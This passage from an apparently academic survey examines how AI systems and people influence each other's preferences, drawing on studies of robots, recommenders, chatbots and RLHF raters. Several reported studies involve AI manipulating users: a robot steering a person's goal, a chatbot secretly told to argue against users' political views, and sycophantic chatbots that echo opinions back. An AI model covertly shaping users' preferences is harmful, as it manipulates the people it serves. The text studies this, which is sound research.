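*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to shaping preferences, but only with simulated people. It includes a person's "internal model" in the state of a robot's MDP. This model can contain her goal, her preferences or her beliefs about how the robot moves, and it changes by a rule that a neural network estimates from her behaviour. In one simulation, a person steering a robot arm wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full, and the robot knew which tray had room. The robot was rewarded for completing the task with little intervention, with no explicit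 reward for changing her mind. Still, a robot that planned with the learned rule pushed hard towards the better tray early on, until she wanted to use it too, and then needed to help less. A robot that treated her goal as fixed eventually gave up and did what she wanted.

The designers had assumed that the robot knew best. With a worse goal, the same planning would have changed her preference just as readily.

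Tian and colleagues tested with real people only whether the robot could teach them how it moved. They estimated the learning rule from 12 people, then asked 10 others to guide a robot arm that pulled to one side. The teaching robot exaggerated the pull at first, and people controlled the arm significantly better than when they learned alone. But they did not report learning more or understanding the robot better, perhaps because they used each version of the robot for only a few minutes and the difference was hard to notice. Even so, an AI may be able to change what people know without their realising how much it contributed.

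Both experiments suggest that an AI can learn a useful average rule for how people respond in a narrow task. They don't show that it can learn how someone's tastes or political attitudes change over months, which would require data that is much noisier and takes much longer to collect.

### Do small influences add up?

In the taste example, every exposure closes part of the gap and no effect fades. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated exposure under fairly natural conditions. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.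 The others used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

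One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention of it. This happened even though the researchers chose an issue that comes up easily in talk about money and work. After five weeks of low exposure, they also added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings.

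But the scarcity of covert arguments explains only part of the result. Among people who received the covert argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

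Fading could be another reason. If each exposure closed 10% of the remaining gap, ten exposures would close 65% of the original gap. But if half of any shift disappeared before the next exposure, the total would never exceed about 18%, however many exposures there were. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101, about 60% of the shift, remained three weeks later.

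This is evidence against the assumption that influence is plentiful and cumulative, at least for a chatbot raising a single political issue. It doesn't test a trained shaper, because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had practised on a model of its targets. A feed also has far more opportunities to influence people than a chatbot that must wait for a topic to come up. The experiment on X did find a shift in policy priorities within weeks, though a feed covers many issues at once and the experiment measured something different.

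### Goals that stay put

There is least evidence on whether people's goals and learning rules stay the same. LOLA and its successors assume that the other learner keeps pursuing the same return V₂, however much its policy changes. In the taste example, her taste can change, but the rule by which it changes is fixed. Dezfouli and colleagues paid people to pursue a given goal, and Tian and colleagues told participants which path the robot arm should follow, so neither experiment could test whether shaping alters people's goals.

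Velez and colleagues found signs that a user's learning rule may itself change, as it would if she gave less weight to a chatbot she found biased. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

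Such caution offers limited protection in the taste example. If she halves the rate at which her taste follows the feed, a one-step shaper settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5. But an AI with full foresight still serves 1, and if she stays long enough, her taste will still reach 1. To prevent this, she has to leave or keep her taste from following the feed at all.

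## People who act to shape what the AI learns

A listener might skip a song she likes so that her music service won't play too many like it. She is shaping what the service learns, much as a LOLA agent shapes what other agents learn. People can have good reason to do this even when the AI's only goal is to give them what they want.

### Teaching an AI that shares the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this cooperative case as a stochastic game, now often called an *assistance game*. The game is ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where S and T are the states and transition rule, as before, and A^H and A^R are the human's and the robot's actions. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), but only the human sees θ, which describes what she wants. P₀ gives the starting probabilities of s and θ, and γ discounts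 later rewards. Since θ never changes, the model cannot represent preference influence.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, the robot starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it assumes she makes whatever she likes best.

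| She makes | Worth to her | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She likes two staples best, but from that choice the robot would learn only that θ is below one half. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

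Standard methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour assume that people act as they would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is in general not a human's best strategy in these games, so designers should expect users to depart from it. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger assistance games and again found that the human taught, and that the robot did better for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

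### When the AI misreads the lesson

These solutions assume that the two players have coordinated perfectly in advance. A real robot may not know whether a person is teaching it or just doing her own tasks. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for the robot to mistake ordinary behavior for teaching or to mistake teaching for ordinary behavior.

In their example, a robot watches a woman walk and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is fine. If it is, a woman who isn't teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass. If it isn't, both take the pavement. The robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is fine, then sees her on the pavement. That probability falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3 if the robot assumes she isn't teaching, and to 0 if it assumes she is.

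To measure how much the mistakes lower the robot's payoff, suppose it now has an errand. Crossing the grass is worth 6 if the grass is fine and −6 if it isn't, and taking the pavement is worth 0. The robot can also ask first, which lowers its payoff by 1, and then cross only if the answer is yes. After seeing her on the pavement, a robot that assumes plain choice asks, and one that assumes teaching takes the pavement. The average payoffs are as follows.

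| | She chooses plainly | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes plain choice | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Robot assumes teaching | 1.5 | 3 |

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, mistaking plain choice for teaching (a payoff of 1.5 here) is at least as bad as mistaking teaching for plain choice (2.5). When the person chooses plainly, a robot that reads her correctly does at least as well as one that assumes she is teaching, so 2.25 ≥ 1.5. And when the robot assumes plain choice, the person does at least as well by teaching as by choosing plainly, so 2.5 ≥ 2.25.

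The robot's worst case is therefore better if it assumes plain choice, but its average result may not be. In this example, the robot should assume teaching if more than 60% of people teach.

Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or penalised. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others, the teachers, also earned the points of a learner who would watch them. The teachers visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles. Even so, the algorithm that assumed people were only choosing a good route for themselves identified the penalised colours slightly, though not significantly, better than the one that assumed they were teaching, even from the teachers' routes. Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences in how much people teach, but letting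 the algorithm estimate this for each person made no difference. They also show that one model can predict people's actions better than another but infer their goals less accurately.

### A person who is still finding out what she likes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows her own reward function. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the human learns from the reward of each pull, while the robot sees which arms she pulls but not the rewards. Chan and colleagues find that a human who does better alone does not always do better with the robot's help, because a less effective strategy may give the robot more information about her rewards.

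Suppose one radio station pleases a listener 80% of the time and another 40%. A methodical listener tries each station ten times, then stays for good with whichever pleased her more often. She ends up on the better station about 97% of the time, so in the long run she enjoys about 79% of what she hears. An impulsive listener asks for the same station again if she enjoyed the last song and for the other if she didn't. She spends three quarters of her time on the better station and enjoys 70% of the songs.

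Suppose a helper sees each request and decides which station plays. The methodical listener's first twenty requests follow a schedule, so the helper learns nothing from them. After that, it knows only which station she settled on, so it can do no better than obey, and she still enjoys 79% of songs. The impulsive listener's requests each show whether she enjoyed the last song. A helper that knows her habit can build a full record of which songs she enjoyed and eventually keep her on the better station, where she enjoys 80%. A helper that simply obeyed her requests would keep switching stations.

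### Steering a recommender

A recommender system may serve goals that differ from its user's, and its model of her is usually crude. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) studies a repeated game in which a platform first commits to an algorithm and a set of user types. The user knows both and chooses how to respond, taking into account what the platform will eventually infer about her.

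Cen and colleagues' main example is a platform that recommends horror films and comedies. Suppose there are ten of each, and a user likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. The platform earns 1 for each click and sorts people into horror fans, comedy fans and those who watch anything. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform puts her in the third group and shows her equal numbers of each, of which she likes 60%. If she ignores the comedies, it treats her as a horror fan, and she likes 80% of what she sees. The platform also gains, because she clicks more often. They prove that in this kind of example, a strategic user never earns the platform less than a naive one, as long as the algorithm stays the same.

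Suppose the platform considers a filter for offensive content that would remove five of the horror films she likes and all six comedies she dislikes. She has clicked on three of the five remaining horror films and on no comedies, so the platform expects her click rate to fall to 60%. But she would actually switch to clicking only on comedies, and she likes all four that are left, so the platform would reject a filter that benefits both it and her. Cen and colleagues prove that such forecasts can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is very similar to the old one and the platform's set of user models is nearly complete.

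*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that steering can require sacrifices from users even when the platform's goals are exactly the same as theirs. In the paper's model, the platform observes what new users consume during a trial period, then decides what to recommend. Users with minority tastes may skip mainstream content they enjoy so that the platform doesn't mistake them for the majority.

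For example, suppose 80% of new users are pop fans and 20% are jazz fans. The platform offers everyone a hit that both groups enjoy, sees who plays it, and then recommends a genre. Playing the hit is worth 1 to a user, and the recommendation is worth 5 if it is the right genre and 0 if it is the wrong one. In one equilibrium, everyone plays the hit, so the platform learns nothing and recommends pop to all, and jazz fans get 1. In another, jazz fans skip the hit, the platform recommends jazz to anyone who skips it, and jazz fans get 5. Pop fans get 6 in both.

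One remedy Haupt and colleagues propose is to promise users that the platform will ignore whether they play mainstream content. On its own, this would take the jazz fans back to 1, because the hit was their only way to identify themselves. Another is to offer more informative content in the trial period. If the trial also included a jazz track, jazz fans could play both that and the hit and still get their recommendations.

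*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a recommendation system that explores too little. When users rate items truthfully, the system learns the majority's tastes well but recommends popular items that minority users dislike. Majority users can sometimes correct this by collectively overrating the items that the minority prefers.

### How many people do this?

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60 said they acted to influence their feed. Some watched videos to the end because they wanted that category in their feed, even if the videos themselves didn't interest them.

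In a music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the public's taste in music. On average, those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more within the first five seconds. All participants heard randomly chosen songs, so differences in what the algorithm played cannot explain this.

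If people were acting to shape their recommendations, information about what the algorithm tracked should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. Some participants may have taken the information as a hint about what to do. But that doesn't easily explain why people who were told that listening time mattered used the like and dislike buttons less than people who were told nothing, since the message didn't mention the buttons.

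By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues that most users are unlikely to behave strategically, and that those who do probably have a very limited understanding of the system and are often helping a favourite creator. The experiment doesn't refute this, because participants were told how the algorithm worked, and real platforms seldom explain theirs. In a survey after the experiment, ChatGPT classified about 47% of participants as describing strategic behaviour on the platforms they use, but its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten runs. The evidence shows that many people can deliberately steer a recommender, but not how much of their everyday clicking is meant to do so.

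### Raters who exaggerate

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers a reward function from their answers, and developers train the AI to score well on it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to shift the result toward what they want.

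Their two-rater example could describe a chatbot choosing between two styles of answer. Style A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, while style B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. If both are truthful, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the algorithm picks A. But if the rater who cares about brevity pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and the algorithm picks B. She gains 0.25, and the other rater loses 0.5.

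A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one of ten raters can fail the other nine, and two fixed options may both be bad for everyone. But ignoring misreporting can be worse, since under one existing method a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

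One compromise is to take the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature. Suppose five raters want formality levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5.4, and the rater who wants 7 can raise it to 7 by claiming to want 15. The median is 5, and she can't raise it by exaggerating because her preference is already above it.

With estimated preferences, a rater can still gain a little by misreporting, but her gain shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes. If there are also many raters, the result approaches the best possible. The method avoids the worst case by assuming that the AI can adjust each feature independently. This assumption fails for the two styles above, since neither is both brief and warm.

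### Training people to suit the algorithm

Designers can also change how raters answer instead of changing the algorithm. An algorithm might assume that people compare two clips of a driving game by the points scored in each, when they really compare how well each driver did given where they started. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025) tested three ways of bringing people's answers closer to such an assumption. The researchers showed participants the quantities the algorithm assumed they were comparing, trained them to use a particular rule, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects.

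The researchers aimed to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. If this works, it helps people. It would become preference influence if, for example, raters who had learned to leave the riskiness of the driving out of their answers gradually stopped caring about it. The studies couldn't test for this because the researchers had assigned participants their goals. To test for it later, researchers would have to ask raters about their own goals, away from the interface.

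### When a click is a message

The link that Carroll and colleagues draw between clicks and real-time reward assumes that a click only expresses an evaluation. For a strategic user, a click also has consequences. Let u be her enjoyment of an item, and let V be the value she expects from later recommendations. She clicks if

u + V(after clicking) − V(after ignoring) > 0.

A change in her clicks may therefore come from a change in u, which could be preference influence, or from a change in the V terms, which is a change of tactics. The film fan who switches from horror to comedy after the filter arrives appears to have reversed her tastes, although they haven't changed. Her tastes could also change without affecting her clicks, for example if she gradually came to like all ten comedies in the original catalogue but still ignored them out of habit. Even a rise in clicks under a new algorithm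 can mislead because, as Cen and colleagues point out, users may be clicking more to correct it.

To separate the two, researchers can vary what a choice will affect while keeping the content the same, as the music-player experiment did. They could also offer a private mode and compare people's choices in it before and after a period with the AI. In Haupt and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 100 respondents said they would watch different or more varied content in such a mode. The comparison works only if people believe the mode is private.

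People may click on a post or follow an account to influence what their feed shows them. Their answers to researchers are less likely to have that purpose, so in the experiment on X, the shift in policy priorities is better evidence of changed opinions than the new follows.

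## Loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other

A person's tastes can shift even when neither she nor the AI is trying to change the other. Suppose a woman uses an AI to draft her emails. The AI learns her style from her edits, and she gradually comes to like the style she reads every day. Let 0 stand for a plain style and 1 for a flowery one. In each round, her taste x closes a share a of the gap to the AI's style y, and the AI closes a share b of the gap to her taste:

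x′ = x + a(y − x)

y′ = y + b(x − y)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that each round multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. The sum bx + ay never changes, because her step adds ab(y − x) to it and the AI's step takes the same amount away. If the two meet at m, then (a + b)m must equal the starting sum, so

m = (b · person + a · AI)/(a + b),

where "person" and "AI" are the starting positions.

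If a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, and the woman starts at 0 and the AI at 1, the gap between them halves each round and both end at 0.2. The AI adapts faster, so it moves four times as far, much as the fast machine in the bar-height experiments became the follower. Her taste also moves, which is preference influence because she would have stayed at 0 without the AI. An auditor looking for an incentive to influence her would find none, because the AI's rule only copies her. The AI's learning limits its influence, since she would have moved all the way to 1 if it had never learned (b = 0).

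### What decides where a loop ends

A person and an AI system that both learn very fast may never converge. If each fully adopts the other's last position (a = b = 1), they swap positions every round, forever.

Other sources of influence can undo the shift. Suppose the emails she gets from friends also pull her a tenth of the way back towards 0 each round. Both she and the AI then end at 0, because nothing pulls the AI back towards 1. If the developer also pulls the AI a tenth of the way back to its house style of 1 each round, she settles at 1/6 and the AI at 1/3. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) cites a model in which social ties between users similarly weaken a recommender's effects.

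A small bias can matter more than the starting positions. If the AI makes its style 0.01 more flowery every round, the gap stays at about 0.02, but the pair drift by 0.2 every hundred rounds. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes such a bias in groups of language models, where each exchange slightly shifts the group's average. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that disagreement among such models shrank exponentially, as averaging predicts. But the opinion they settled on depended strongly on the topic and the models' built-in biases, and hardly at all on their starting opinions. These groups contained no people, so they are evidence only about the AI's side of a loop, and even that side varies between models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a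 rule that keeps agents partly anchored to their first opinions best fitted three of six language models, while a rule that pushes agents towards the extremes best fitted another.

Random shocks add up in the same way, because nothing in the basic loop pulls the pair back to where they began.

When many people share one AI, the loop also removes differences between them. Suppose tastes run from 0 to 1, half the users start at 0 and half at 1, and the AI starts at 0.5 and learns from their average. If each user moves a tenth of the way toward the AI each round, the average never changes, but everyone's taste converges to 0.5, a shift of half the scale for each person.

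### When people choose between models

Several AI models can split people into groups when each model learns only from its own users. Suppose tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two models start at 0.45 and 0.55, and everyone uses the nearer one. The first model's users average 0.25. At the learning rates above, they and their model meet at (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.45)/0.5 = 0.29, and the other group meets at 0.71. The gap between the models has grown from 0.1 to 0.42, and nobody is left in the middle. If both models had learned from all the users, everyone would have ended at 0.5. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, found in simulations that some starting distributions of opinion polarise more easily than others.

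*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for two of the steps. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. The researchers then trained pairs of identical models. One copy in each pair got 90% of its feedback from simulated Democrats, and the other got 90% from simulated Republicans. The two copies gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the type of model. In every run, the average difference went in the expected direction.

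To combine the steps, the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models. Models that started slightly to the left or right usually kept their order while moving further apart, but only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. When they reassigned the feedback to models at random, most of the divergence disappeared.

Törnberg and colleagues deliberately used lopsided feedback, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's products. They also didn't test whether people would notice the differences that the training produced and choose accordingly. The models diverged, but the study doesn't show that users' opinions diverge as a result.

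### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that loops between people and language models can entrench false beliefs. They use *lock-in* to mean that some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or vanish. In their model, an AI and N − 1 people each take noisy measurements of some quantity. The people report their overall beliefs to the AI, which combines them and reports back. The AI weights each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's by λ₂.

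People mistakenly treat the AI's report as independent evidence when it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.1. If each person has one unit of confidence, the AI gains 100 × 0.1 = 10 units from them, and each person then gains 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit back, as if it were new. In general, each round trip multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the early measurements determine what everyone ends up believing. If it is below 1, beliefs approach the truth. (The theorem as printed concerns each person's private average, which always approaches the truth, so the intended quantity must be their overall belief.) The sycophantic chatbots described earlier can similarly mislead a user within one conversation by returning her own opinion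 to her as evidence.

The theorem counts any belief that isn't exactly right as "false", so it is less alarming than it sounds. If 100 people make independent errors, their early measurements will average out close to the truth, and the group may lock in an answer that is only slightly wrong. The danger is greater if everyone starts with the same bias, but the model assumes they don't.

Qiu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people and a trusted authority. The authority read everyone's opinion on a topic and broadcast a summary, and the people then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Averaging alone would not move a group that started around the middle to an extreme, so the language model's own tendencies probably contributed.

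Their evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three points when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They examined these switches because most other influences would change gradually. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

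Qiu and colleagues call this observational evidence preliminary. A new version has different strengths, so people may start bringing it different tasks on the day of the switch. People may also ask about fewer moral topics without having changed their moral views.

### Loops in the laboratory

Experiments can establish causes more firmly, though over much shorter periods. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), a small bias passed from people to an AI and then to other people.

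1. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. A neural network trained on these answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged each group of faces, then saw the network's answer. Their own first answers went from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the sixth.

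When people took the network's place in the second step, the bias did not grow. Labels also mattered, since people who saw the network's answers but thought they came from another person reached only 55%.

The network became more biased than the people it learned from, which an AI in the linear loop never does, because their answers were noisy. If the answers were unrelated to the faces, the network would be most accurate if it always gave the more common answer. The researchers confirmed this by training it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then classified every group of faces as "more sad". When they trained it on correct labels altered to contain the same small bias, it reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

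In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate, so learning from an AI does not always make people more biased. Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not show this increase.

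Nobody retrained the network on the third group's answers, so the experiment shows both links of a loop but not what happens when the loop repeats. The first group's bias also moved in the opposite direction, shrinking with practice before any AI was involved. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the effects last, and they measured judgements rather than wants.

Mutual learning can also give both sides something that neither had. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), 69 people each played a naming game with an AI. The two had to sort ten shapes into categories and agree on names for them, but the person saw the shapes in grey and the AI received only their colour values. Over 200 turns, one proposed a name for a shape and the other accepted or rejected it.

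One version of the AI decided whether to accept a name by how well the name fitted its own observations. If its category for a shape was half as likely under the new name as under the current one, it accepted the new name half the time. A second version accepted every name, and a third rejected every name. The researchers compared each version's names with those that someone with both sets of observations would infer. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.77 for the version that weighed the evidence, 0.72 for the one that always accepted and 0.47 for the one that always rejected. The first two scores did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives clearer evidence for listening to the person than for weighing what she says. Okumura and colleagues point out that agreeing on names for shapes is very different from agreeing on values.

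### Trusting and checking

How much an AI influences someone may depend on how closely they check it, and their level of checking can also change. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as a reduction in checking. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to simulated populations of users and developers who copy whatever behavior earns more.

In the main example, a product is worth 4 a round to the user if it is safe and −0.8 if it isn't. The developer earns 4 when someone uses the product. It pays 0.5 to make the product safe, or a penalty of 0.1 if the product is unsafe. Users who check the product stop using it after the first of ten rounds if it is unsafe. If we consider only users who always check and users who never do, we can see why the populations might cycle.

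- A safe product earns its developer 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a trusting user but only 0.39 from one who checks. Safety therefore pays only if more than about 11% of users check.
- When products are safe, checking is a wasted cost, so fewer people do it and developers start cutting corners.
- Trusting users then lose 0.8 a round. If checking costs 0.5, those who check lose only 0.58, so checking spreads again and safety returns. If it costs 1, they lose 1.08, so checking doesn't recover.

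The full simulation has five kinds of user, including some who check only occasionally and some who never adopt the product. The simulation cycles when the cost of checking is 0.5. When the cost is 1, developers stop making safe products and users stop adopting the products. When the cost is low, products become safe and people use them widely. However, the paper's analysis shows that this last outcome is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, which it doesn't here. Unless checking is free, the simulation may not have run long enough for safety to break down.

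In another version, users and developers learn by trial and error. When they tried a random option 10% of the time, 56% of developers still made safe products even with a checking cost of 2. When they did so only 1% of the time, safety collapsed at that cost. Bashir and colleagues did not test any of this on people.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, makes a purely theoretical argument about a similar problem among users. Each gains by accepting AI output unchecked, but if everyone does so, errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma and argues that careful users may have to delegate once most others do. But in a prisoner's dilemma, delegating is the better choice whatever others do, so users would have reason to delegate even if most others didn't. Lock-in would fit better with a game in which checking is the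 better choice as long as most people check. Hila also thinks that a committed minority of careful users, or rules set by institutions, could prevent lock-in.

### Telling a loop from a common trend

People and AI systems may converge because both are following something else, such as the news or a fashion. Suppose the woman and her email AI ignore each other, but at each step both move half the remaining distance to a fashion at 0.2. She then moves from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and the AI moves from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. They pass through the same positions in the loop, so nobody could tell from a record of the two, however detailed, which explanation was right.

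An experiment could. If the developer freezes the AI at 1, her taste changes as follows.

| Round | Loop, AI learning | Loop, AI frozen | Common trend, AI learning or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

A company could run this test by delaying updates for a random group of users. Outsiders could test the AI's effect on people with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. To test people's effect on the AI, developers could train copies of a model on feedback from different groups, or shuffle the feedback between them, as Törnberg and colleagues did in simulation.

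Such studies would need to follow the same people over time. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) examines whether individuals' opinions can change greatly while surveys show a similar spread of opinion. This is possible in principle, since the totals stay the same when two people swap opinions.

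## Judging influence when both sides adapt

The email assistant that learned a woman's style also shifted her taste by a fifth of the scale, although nobody intended it. Whether such a change is bad is a separate question, and researchers designed most tests of bad influence for a passive human. These tests compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, check whether the AI's objective favours the change, or score the result by somebody's preferences. All of them are harder to apply when the person responds to the AI.

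### What she expects from an AI that does nothing

Carroll and colleagues use doing nothing as their baseline for influence. Suppose a news feed can push sensational stories or show posts in chronological order, which we count as doing nothing. Over a month, each daily hour of pushed stories raises a user's appetite for sensational news by 4 points, and each daily hour of the chronological feed raises it by 1. She uses the feed for one hour a day if she expects it to push sensational stories and for five if she doesn't.

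| What the feed does | What she expects | Hours a day | Rise in appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | Pushing | 1 | 4 |
| Shows posts in order | Pushing | 1 | 1 |
| Shows posts in order | Posts in order | 5 | 5 |

Pushing raises her appetite by 3 points compared with the second row and lowers it by 1 compared with the third, yet both rows describe a feed that does nothing. The baseline therefore has to specify what she expects as well as what the feed does. Comparing with the second row isolates the effect of the stories themselves. Comparing with the third is more useful to a regulator considering a public ban on pushing, because users would hear about the ban. An auditor who wanted both figures would need a group for each row and would have to ask people what they expected. Secretly switching some users to the chronological feed would give only the first comparison.

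*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses a more drastic baseline, a world in which nobody turned the AI on. But people who build an AI almost certainly mean to use it. The paper notes that if the AI failed to start, they would probably question their estimates and try again. The people in this baseline are therefore behaving unusually too.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines for measuring an AI system's side effects, and each can also be applied to the system's influence on people's tastes. If the baseline is the starting state, any change counts against an assistant, so it has a reason to stop a teenager's tastes from maturing. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI never acted, the AI may undo its own good work. For example, an AI tutor that got a pupil through an exam by making her fond of algebra would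 then have a reason to restore her dislike. The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason to undo earlier changes, but detecting delayed effects requires simulating what would happen afterwards in each case.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a user may stop keeping a list of her medicines because an assistant reminds her to take them. If the assistant then stops reminding her, she could come to harm, even though she would have managed well had she never relied on it.

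### One objective, several equilibria

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence refers to every optimal policy, but in a game, the optimal policies depend on what the user does. Suppose we change the feed game so that a user who relies on the feed also pays for extra features, but only if the service holds back. The service's payoff is listed first.

| | User stays guarded | User relies on the feed |
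|---|---|---|
| Service pushes | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Service holds back | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |

Suppose also that pushing changes users' tastes even when they are guarded, because they still see some of what the service pushes. In one equilibrium, the service pushes and users stay guarded, while in another it holds back and they rely on it. The service has the same goal of maximising revenue in both, but it has an incentive to influence users only in the first.

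In a third equilibrium, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability, so the service pushes half the time. Holding back all the time would be just as profitable, so not every optimal policy influences users. By the definition, the service has no incentive to influence users, even though it does influence them.

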